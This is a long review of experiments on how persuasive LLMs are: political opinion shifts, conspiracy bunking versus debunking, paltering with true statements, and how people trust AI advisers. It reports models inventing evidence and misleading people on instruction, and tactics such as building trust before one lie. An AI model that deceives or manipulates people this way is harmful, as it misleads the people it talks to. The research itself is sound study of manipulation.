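Most of the LLMs' claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate every claim from 0 to 100, and 81 percent scored above 50, the threshold they set for accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.84.

The most persuasive models and instructions tended to be the least accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Its accuracy rate was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. Reward modeling made the open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, while imitation training made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

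These percentages don't show that the number of accurate claims also rose. If the March version of GPT-4o made 25 claims when told to use facts, about 15 or 16 were accurate and 9 or 10 were not. Under other instructions, it made at most about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones. People therefore received roughly twice as many accurate claims, and more than four times as many inaccurate ones, when the model was told to use facts.

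Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what an operator could achieve by combining the most persuasive model, instruction, post-training and personalization. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, even though no one had asked for falsehoods. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

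### Whether false claims persuade better

This trade-off has two plausible explanations. False claims might be more persuasive, since a model can invent a statistic that fits its argument exactly. Or they might be a by-product of making many claims, because a model that has used the best-known facts has to turn to more obscure ones, which it is more likely to get wrong. David Rand, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, favors the by-product explanation. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

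Hackenburg and colleagues told the open model Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, and it did not become more persuasive. Its effect was 0.7 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a weak test of whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. At ten claims per conversation, that is one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations.

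In a second analysis, the researchers used all the experimental conditions to test whether those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive, controlling for the total number of claims. They found no sign that replacing accurate claims with inaccurate ones increased persuasion.

In a comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with opinion change, for both humans and AI. Participants could not tell when a persuader was unreliable. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of just 0.05 with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims made people feel they had learned a lot just as often as accurate ones did.

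Together, these results favor the by-product explanation, but none of the experiments randomly assigned how accurate a persuader was. Unlike experiments on bunking and debunking, they also didn't compare true positions with false ones.

If falsehoods are only a by-product, an honest operator can remove them without losing much persuasive effect. If each claim does add 0.3 points, deleting the seven or so false claims from a maximally persuasive conversation would reduce its 15.9-point effect by about 2 points, and replacing them with accurate claims would not reduce it at all. At ClaimCheck's running cost of about $1 per 100 claims, checking the whole conversation would cost about 23 cents. An operator who cares only about persuasion has little reason to pay that, because listeners do not penalize the false claims.

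In the comparison with experts, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. Someone who hears from one of the more accurate models instead of a human campaigner may end up better informed, even if the model argues for only one side.

### Candidates in three countries

People may hold firmer views about a famous politician than about most policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change how people felt about candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They also ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. They told participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, randomly assigned them to a bot that supported one side or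 the other, and measured their preferences before and after the conversation.

More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with bots that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris bot moved 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Pro-Trump bots also moved likely Harris voters toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved much more, by about 10 points. One possible reason is that most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and had made up their minds.

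The 3.9-point shift is how far Trump voters moved on the scale, not the percentage who switched sides. Someone who moves from 100 to 96 still strongly prefers the same candidate. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, which covers an earlier version with only the American experiments, one referee raised this problem and asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint of the scale. Another questioned whether such a small shift could meaningfully influence an election where voters hear many competing messages.

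The bots mostly argued politely and with evidence. In his announcement of the results, *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, Rand (2025) reported that bots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The researchers had not told them to do this. Two campaigns that give the same model equivalent instructions may therefore spread different amounts of misinformation.

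The less accurate bots still changed people's preferences. One referee pointed out that accuracy did not correlate with persuasive success and suggested deliberately adding or removing misinformation to test whether it had an effect. Lin and colleagues did test the role of facts in general by forbidding some bots to use them, and those bots were less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that this restriction may make a model worse at conversation overall, so the test does not isolate the effect of evidence.

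The effects on candidate preference were larger than researchers usually report for political advertisements. Comparing results across studies is difficult because they recruit different people, so Chen and colleagues tested a campaign video and LLM conversations in a single experiment. The pro-immigration video increased the share of participants who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and the conversations increased it by 20.3 points. But the video lasted no more than a minute, while a typical conversation contained over 600 words from the chatbot, so the video may have had a larger effect per minute.

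### How long the effects last and whether people act

Much of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the comparison with expert persuaders in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation many months before an election would probably make little difference. None of these experiments tested whether regular conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

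Campaigns also want people to act, and the methods that change opinions don't always lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs ask UK adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. The conversations increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

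Giving participants facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined several techniques. Helping people plan when and how they would act was one of the more successful single techniques. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

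Accuracy can only partly protect people from manipulation. A fact-checker can examine the claims a chatbot uses to change someone's opinion, but a message urging an existing supporter to sign a petition tonight may contain no claim to check. Such a message works equally well on a supporter whose belief is mistaken.

AI has also persuaded people to give more to charity. In the last experiment comparing AI with experts, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

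The main objection to all these experiments is that the researchers paid people to take part. Participants in the 2025 experiments could have stopped after two turns and still received their fee, but on average they continued for seven, so the payment doesn't fully explain their engagement. However, they had already volunteered for a survey, and people who volunteer may be more open to persuasion than people who would ignore a political chatbot. A real campaign would also have to find and keep its listeners, which may cost far more than the conversations. The measured effects therefore apply to people willing to listen, and a campaign can't estimate its total effect by multiplying them by the number of voters it would like to reach.

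## Whether true positions persuade better than false ones

Political issues are a poor test of whether true positions persuade better than false ones, because often neither side is simply true. Conspiracy theories are a better test, since most of the ones people name are false. Early research on AI and conspiracy theories gave a hopeful result.

### The 2024 debunking experiments

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested a common view in psychology that belief in conspiracy theories meets emotional needs and so resists evidence. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs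 or cats.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27 percent of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The second experiment found a difference of 12.3 points. The effect had not detectably faded after two months, unlike the changes in political opinion that researchers later measured. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading.

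Bonnefon and Bago, in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, welcomed this as evidence that AI could do some good after years of warnings about misinformation. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Dialogues on Democracy*, that AI conversations reduced confidence in election fraud claims among Republicans who endorsed them, with the largest drops among the strongest election deniers. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that researchers have also used a chatbot called DebunkBot against theories that were still emerging.

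These results don't show that true positions persuade better than false ones, because the AI argued only against the conspiracy theories. A model that could persuade people of anything would have produced the same results. Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledged this and called the comparison between true and false content a key open question.

In 1.2 percent of cases in their data, the participant named a theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. The model had the same instruction to argue against it, but belief did not fall. This is only weak evidence that true beliefs are harder to argue against, because it comes from about 26 people and the model may have conceded that they were right.

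People can also lose confidence in a belief without hearing any evidence against it. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that offered no facts and only asked people who believed a conspiracy theory about their reasons and doubts. Their belief weakened. But when the researchers asked other people to reflect on their doubts about ordinary ideas, such as spicy food being good for the metabolism, those beliefs weakened about as much. If debunking works partly by making people doubt themselves, that self-doubt would weaken true beliefs too.

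### The same model on both sides

Costello and colleagues added the missing comparison in 2026. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued either for it (bunking) or against it (debunking). The first three studies appeared in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, and a later, retitled version added the fourth.

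Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and Study 2 used the ordinary version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it was on. In Study 3, the researchers removed this permission and told the model to use only accurate claims (a "truth constraint"). An LLM with web search then rated the claims that supported the model's assigned side.

| | Change from bunking | Change from debunking | False claims, bunking | False claims, debunking |
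|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Study 2: ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Study 3: GPT-4o with a truth constraint | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. With them, the model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of bunking conversations, the same share as without them, and was about as persuasive. Neither study detected a persuasive advantage for the truth. The confidence intervals allow for an advantage of up to about 1 point in Study 1 and 3.6 points in Study 2, which would be small compared with effects of 12 or 13 points.

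However, participants had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so bunking supported their existing views while debunking contradicted them. If people are easier to persuade when the persuader agrees with them, this difference could have hidden a real advantage for true positions.

### What the truth constraint changed

The truth constraint reduced the effect of bunking by almost two-thirds but did not detectably reduce the effect of debunking, creating a truth advantage of about 6 points. Without the constraint, the debunking model had also made some false claims, especially in Study 1, but its effect evidently did not depend on them.

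This happened in two ways. In 14.8 percent of bunking conversations, the model did not try to promote the theory, and belief in it fell by 14.4 points. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model had often started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest of the bunking conversations, the model did argue for the theory, but its effect was only 64 percent as large as the ordinary model's.

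Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which the model did not comply, but their figures suggest a more even split. If the model had complied as often as before and only argued less persuasively, bunking would have moved belief by a little under 8 points, about 4 points less than in Study 2. The conversations in which it did not comply account for the other 3 points or so of the drop.

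The split matters because a determined operator can work around refusals more easily than around a lack of good evidence. For a fair comparison, the researchers looked only at conversations where the model would have complied with either instruction. Debunking was still more persuasive, but by only 3.1 points (interval 0.1 to 6.1). The researchers had not registered a separate analysis plan for Study 3, so they treat all its results as exploratory.

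Study 4 tested four newer models. Their instructions again allowed them to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from the models' own training. Three of them usually complied:

| | Tried to bunk | False claims, bunking | Change from bunking | Change from debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points | −17.1 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points | −18.5 points |
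| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points | −25.3 points |

GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent and refused in 15.6 percent, so belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among participants assigned to bunking.

Claude had the largest bunking effect of the three models in the table, although it had the lowest share of false claims. The models differ in many other ways, but this result fits the evidence from political conversations that replacing true claims with false ones does not make an argument more persuasive. All three also moved people further than GPT-4o had, perhaps partly because the models in Study 4 wrote about twice as much per conversation as ordinary GPT-4o.

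GPT-5.2 shows that a capable commercial model can be very hard to use for bunking, but a dishonest operator can choose a different model, and three of the four that the researchers tested would have worked. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what any current model would do. The more lasting result is that models from the same period behaved in opposite ways when given the same instructions, so developers' choices can create or remove a truth advantage.

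### Misleading with true statements

Even with the truth constraint, bunking increased belief by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering.

Here is an invented example. A million adults have received a new vaccine, and a chatbot tells someone who is hesitant about it:

- A healthy doctor died two weeks after his injection.
- Health officials are investigating his death.
- In total, 100 people died within two weeks of their injections.

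All three statements are true, but the listener will probably conclude that the vaccine is killing people. If about 1 in every 10,000 people of these ages dies in any two-week period, then about 100 of the million would have died in those two weeks without the vaccine, and the figure gives no reason to think the vaccine is dangerous.

A fact-checker who checks each of the three claims will find them all accurate. The error is in the conclusion the chatbot left the listener to draw, and the chatbot never mentioned the ordinary death rate, which would correct that error. To catch the problem, the fact-checker has to guess what the listener will infer and then look for evidence that is missing from the text.

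Automated systems can fail in the same way. Some break a claim into parts, verify each part against trusted sources, and then check that the conclusion follows logically. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) objects that such a system will approve a sentence that is literally compatible with the facts but implies something false. Its example is a sentence about a couple's fight and breakup, which is true but misleading if one of them had already decided to leave before the fight.

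Something similar to the vaccine example happened on Facebook in early 2021. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes research on the vaccine-related links people saw there. The most viewed was a mainstream news story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was responsible. The story received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as everything Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation combined.

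The researchers estimated that unflagged content casting doubt on the vaccine reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. Flagged stories did more harm per view, but far fewer people saw them. The exact multiple is uncertain because it depends on a model that predicted the effects of 13,206 links from experiments with 130 headlines. The gap in views comes directly from Facebook's data.

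An LLM may slant the facts without being told to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations three favorable and three unfavorable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The models rarely left out facts in the second version, but they tended to put favorable facts earlier and describe them in more flattering language. For example, a maximum of $8,900 could become "just $8,900".

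Checking whether a summary includes all the important facts would therefore miss much of this slant. Giannouris and colleagues measured only how the text changed, so their results don't show how much the slant would affect a reader's decision.

Leaving out facts can persuade even a listener who expects it. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) builds on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory that studies how someone can influence a decision by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a company sells ten supplements, of which three work, and a customer will buy any supplement that has at least a 50 percent chance of working. If the company reveals which ones work, the customer buys those three. If it reveals nothing, each supplement has a 30 percent chance of working, so the customer buys none.

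The company can do better by designing a test that all three good supplements and three of the bad ones pass, then truthfully reporting which six passed. The customer knows how the test works, calculates that each of the six has a 50 percent chance of being good, and buys them all. The company sells twice as many as it would with full disclosure, without lying or giving the customer a wrong idea of the odds. A real listener who doesn't know what the persuader is leaving out is easier to mislead than this customer.

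A dishonest persuader limited to true statements kept most of its effect in Study 3, where the bunking conversations in which GPT-4o complied had 64 percent of the usual effect. Costello and colleagues also found that the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims increased belief by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, close to the average for all bunking conversations. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because the model may have been most accurate when the theory itself had some truth in it.

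### Large shifts and corrections

The average effects in Study 1 were about equal, but belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 percent of debunking conversations, compared with 7 percent of bunking conversations. Bunking more often produced a small shift. This suggests that bunking convinced many people that their theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs. The pattern was the same with the newer models in Study 4.

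Part of this difference may come from the scale. Participants in Study 1 started at 55 on average, so they had somewhat more room to fall than to rise. Someone who starts at 70, for example, can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40.

The researchers could not ethically leave participants with false beliefs the study had given them, so after each bunking conversation they showed the participant a notice saying that the AI might have used false information. A new instance of GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In Study 1, belief fell 19.2 points from its level after bunking, ending 5.8 points below where it started. In Study 2, it ended 3.2 points below where it started.

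The correction more than undid the effect of the bunking. But participants in Study 1 who received only debunking finished 12.1 points below their starting level, about 6 points lower than those who heard the false case first. This suggests that bunking followed by a correction leaves people with more belief in the theory than debunking alone does, although the two kinds of conversation had different instructions.

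In Study 4, the researchers gave the same kind of correction to people in the debunking group, since the models that argued against the theory might also have invented evidence. Belief in the theory stayed low, which makes sense if the remaining evidence still supports the debunking. A false conclusion is more likely to depend on false claims.

These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, from a model that had the whole transcript and the instructions behind it, and participants first had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims. Someone who has a misleading conversation at home may never get a correction. The 2024 experiments found that the effect of debunking lasted two months, but nobody knows how long the effect of bunking would have lasted, because participants had to be corrected immediately.

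### What people said they would post

People who post about a rumor do more to spread it than people who believe it privately. In Study 4, participants wrote one social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterward, and rated how likely they were to share each. Five LLMs judged how strongly each post supported or opposed the theory.

After debunking, the share of participants who would probably post in favor of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22.2 points. Bunking had much less effect. The share who would probably post in favor rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 points with Grok, but both increases could be due to chance. It did not clearly change with Gemini.

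These figures mean that, in a group of 1,000 people, debunking would lead to 239 fewer people promoting the theory and 222 more speaking against it. Bunking by Claude would lead to about 88 more promoting it and 55 fewer speaking against it.

Costello and colleagues report that debunking changed posting about three times as much as bunking did in conversations where the model followed its instructions, and 28 times as much among all participants.

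The 28-fold ratio includes GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory when told to promote it. Among its bunking participants, the share who would post in favor of the theory fell by 20.8 points. That drop nearly canceled the increases from the other three models, so the average effect of bunking was close to zero, and dividing by it produced a very large, unstable ratio. The 28-fold figure applies to someone who asks one of these four models, chosen at random, for conspiracy propaganda. A real propagandist would pick a model that complies, so the threefold figure better indicates what a campaign could achieve.

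Belief change does not fully explain the gap between private belief and public posting, because debunking still affected posting more than bunking did among participants whose beliefs did not move toward the AI's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they post than about what they believe because sharing something false can damage their reputation. A participant who starts to suspect that a theory is true may still not be sure enough to share it, while one who starts to doubt it has a good reason not to.

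If this holds outside the experiment, truth has an advantage that the belief ratings don't capture, because people who were misled would spread the rumor less often than people who were corrected would speak against it. But no one in the study posted anything. Earlier research has found that what people say they would share is a reasonable guide to what they do share, at least for news articles. This is less clear for people who already belong to a group where posting conspiracy theories earns approval.

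### How participants rated the AI

In Study 1, participants' trust in AI rose after both bunking and debunking conversations, but more after bunking, so they did not gain the distrust that might have protected them from a misleading chatbot. They rated the strength of the bunking model's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model's. They also said the bunking model gave them more new information and seemed more collaborative, and they rated the two models as about equally unbiased. Study 2 gave similar results.

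The paper's abstract and discussion both say that participants rated the AI higher after bunking than after debunking. But one sentence in the paper reports the opposite result for the conversations in which the model complied, pooled across all four studies. In those, participants rated the AI 0.23 standard deviations higher after debunking. The paper does not explain the conflict.

The most likely explanation is that the sentence has the two conditions reversed. Averaged over the four ratings, bunking scored better than debunking by about a quarter of a standard deviation in Studies 1 and 2, almost the same size as the pooled difference. The pooled difference in trust, 0.09, is also the same size as in each of those studies. If the sentence were correct, participants in Studies 3 and 4 would have had to prefer debunking by roughly 0.7 standard deviations to outweigh the earlier results.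 A reversal that large would be hard to overlook, and there is no mention of one in the paper.

The pooled analysis also found no sign that the difference in ratings depended on how many false claims the model made. This agrees with the political experiments, where listeners could not tell which persuaders were unreliable. A friendly manner may make the problem worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong.

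### People who are not undecided

Costello and colleagues accepted only participants who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. This made the comparison fair, but it left out committed believers and people who were confident the theory was false. The 2024 experiments and the work on election denial show that AI can move believers toward the truth. No comparable experiment has tested whether it can move confident skeptics toward a conspiracy theory.

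The omission could hide a truth advantage. Someone who is unsure about a subject has little knowledge to test an argument against, so a false case may sound as good as a true one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a truth advantage in reasoning quizzes only among people who were already very confident in their answers. The equal effects of bunking and debunking may therefore apply mainly to questions on which people have not made up their minds, which are also the questions on which a campaign has most to gain.

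Even among undecided people, some were much easier to move than others. Costello and colleagues used a machine-learning method to estimate how far apart bunking and debunking would leave each person. The gap ranged from 17.5 points in the most resistant quarter of participants to 39.1 in the least resistant quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, while those who used it often were harder to move. Political views made no reliable difference.

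### Paid persuaders and quiz questions

Conspiracy theories are unusual among false claims because they contradict official accounts and often have a community of believers. Quiz questions avoid these complications. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some quiz takers worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

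| | Correct answers | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Judged by how much persuasion changed people's answers from what they chose working alone, Claude was slightly better at misleading people than at helping them, while the human persuaders were equally good at both. On a separate measure, compliance with the persuader, quiz takers followed Claude 89 percent of the time when it was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Most of that gap reflects what people would have chosen without Claude, since those working alone chose the right answer 70 percent of the time.

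Liu and colleagues point out that this comparison has its own problem, because 70 percent of answers were already correct, so a truthful persuader could add at most 30 points while a deceptive one could subtract up to 70. Truth has the advantage when each effect is measured as a share of the answers that could change. Claude removed 41 percent of the wrong answers people would otherwise have given when it was truthful, and 22 percent of the right ones when it was deceptive. Some of this advantage may be because wrong answers are more often guesses, which people give up easily.

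Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A truthful Claude was more likely to help a person who started with the wrong answer than a deceptive Claude was to mislead a person who started with the right one. But most people started with the right answer, so the deceptive Claude had more people to mislead and changed the overall score more.

A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The model raised people's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points when truthful and lowered it by 17.5 when deceptive. The gap between these effects is wider than Claude's, but people working alone already got 75 percent right, which left even less room for improvement.

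Liu and colleagues also looked for what made Claude more persuasive than people. Claude's messages were about five times as long as the human persuaders' and used harder words, but persuasiveness was most clearly linked to words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Claude used these words more often, and persuaders who used them more tended to win more agreement. A persuader can use them just as easily when arguing for a wrong answer as for a right one.

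Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, however, and nearly all of the decline was on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. On those, the share of people who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or roughly 14 points from the first question to the tenth. When it argued for the right answer, there was no significant decline. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, while human persuaders lost no influence whether they argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers were also less willing to follow Claude after seeing it argue for an answer they were confident was wrong, even though they couldn't look anything up.

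## Whether people learn to discount bad AI advice

Most persuasion experiments give people a single conversation with an AI they have never used. In ordinary life, someone may consult the same chatbot every day for years. If people notice when its advice turns out to be wrong and stop listening, a manipulator loses influence with each lie, while an honest adviser keeps it. Truth would then have an advantage over time, even if a single false argument persuades as well as a true one.

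Claude's influence declined over the course of ten quiz questions, which may reflect this kind of learning. Jones and colleagues tested it directly by controlling how often an adviser was right and whether people found out if the advice was right.

### Advice with and without feedback

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its ten-day size. The answer is day 9, but many people are tempted by day 5. In the first two experiments, participants got 49 percent of the questions right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

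Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in the first three experiments was the OpenAI model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer. Some participants received feedback by seeing the correct answer after each conversation.

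| Fifth question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people followed a previously accurate model much more often than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. In the bottom row, people followed the always-wrong model more often by 10 percentage points, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 35 percent of the time if the model's record had no effect. This comparison included only 97 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 points in the always-wrong model's favor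 to 10 points in the other direction.

The bottom two rows come from the third experiment, where the fifth piece of advice was always false. The "always right" model had given correct advice the first four times. With feedback, its false advice led 67 percent of people to abandon a correct answer in which they had been about 95 percent confident, compared with 38 percent without feedback. Feedback therefore protected people from a model that regularly gave false advice but made them more vulnerable to one that had first earned their trust. A manipulator could exploit this by giving accurate advice on everything except the one question it wants to influence.

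Feedback also didn't fully protect people from the model that habitually misled them. When they were unsure of their own answer, 61 percent still followed its advice after seeing it get four questions wrong in a row, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They thought it about equally likely that the model was mistaken and that it had been told to mislead them. Someone who takes a lie for an honest mistake may trust the adviser again too soon.

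*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* also found that giving people feedback and paying them for correct answers did not eliminate their tendency to follow bad AI advice. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer, and could consult an AI. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone got about 46 percent right. Accuracy rose to 71 percent when the AI was right and fell to about 31 percent when it was wrong. Those who consulted the AI followed about 80 percent of its incorrect advice.

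People can learn more from feedback when they get a lot of it and the lesson is simple. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only the confidence it reported, and showed them the answer immediately each time. When the AI was overconfident, people's accuracy rose from 55 percent in the first ten rounds to 87 percent in the last ten. But when the AI was more confident on the questions it got wrong, 44 percent of people failed to learn the pattern. It seems much harder to learn that an adviser is more often wrong when it is confident than to learn that it exaggerates its confidence. People could therefore struggle to discount a persuader that sounds most certain when it is lying.

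### Human advisers and one-line hints

People might trust a chatbot because they build rapport with it, or because they learn how often it is right. To separate these explanations, Jones and colleagues gave some participants in the third experiment a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The hint labeled one answer as correct and gave no reasons.

Conversations persuaded 42 percent of people on the last question, while hints persuaded 17 percent. But people also learned from the hints' track record. With feedback, 25 percent followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6 percent followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. On the researchers' main measure, a good record helped conversations and hints by a similar amount, so rapport may have little to do with that effect, and conversation did not clearly help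 people judge the adviser.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. All participants received feedback, and the advisers had been right either every time or half the time. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83 percent of the time and with the human advisers 65 percent of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser argued for the answer the participant already preferred.

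A good record made people more likely to follow an LLM's advice but had no clear effect for human advisers. On the last question, 90 percent of people followed an LLM that had always been right, compared with 55 percent for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people judge humans less carefully. The human advisers were other participants, who had to argue for an assigned answer on subjects they often knew little about. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the LLM. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. An adviser who gives an absurd reason for a correct answer may get little credit for being right. A knowledgeable human might benefit from a good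 record as much as the LLM did.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs usually starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, the LLM persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, which left little room for it to become more persuasive. Their third experiment fits this conclusion less well, since an accurate model was much more persuasive when feedback had confirmed its accuracy. People may still come to trust an AI more on questions where they are sure of their own answers.

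### When the truth had an advantage

People could also protect themselves without feedback if false arguments sounded weaker than true ones. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling conversations from all four experiments, using only those in which they could separate the effect of the adviser's record from the effect of whether its current argument was true.

How much more successful the LLM was when arguing for the truth depended on how confident people were in their answer before the conversation. The advantage was only about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident, but about 17 points for people who were 90 percent confident.

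Most of this came from people who were already right. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent, the LLM's estimated chance of misleading them fell from 82 to 60 percent. Among people who were wrong, the same rise in confidence lowered its estimated chance of correcting them only from 83 to 77 percent.

Part of the overall truth advantage may have come from the LLM giving up. It abandoned its position in 8 percent of conversations where it had to defend a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 where it defended a true one. Without those conversations, the advantage was no longer quite statistically significant, although the link with confidence became stronger. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, so this part of the advantage may be absent with newer models.

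The truth advantage was clearest for human advisers, who persuaded people 65 percent of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33 percent when arguing for a false one. GPT-5 persuaded people 78 and 63 percent of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a false answer after choosing the correct one themselves. People may be bad at defending something they don't believe, which would give truth an advantage in human debate that LLMs could remove.

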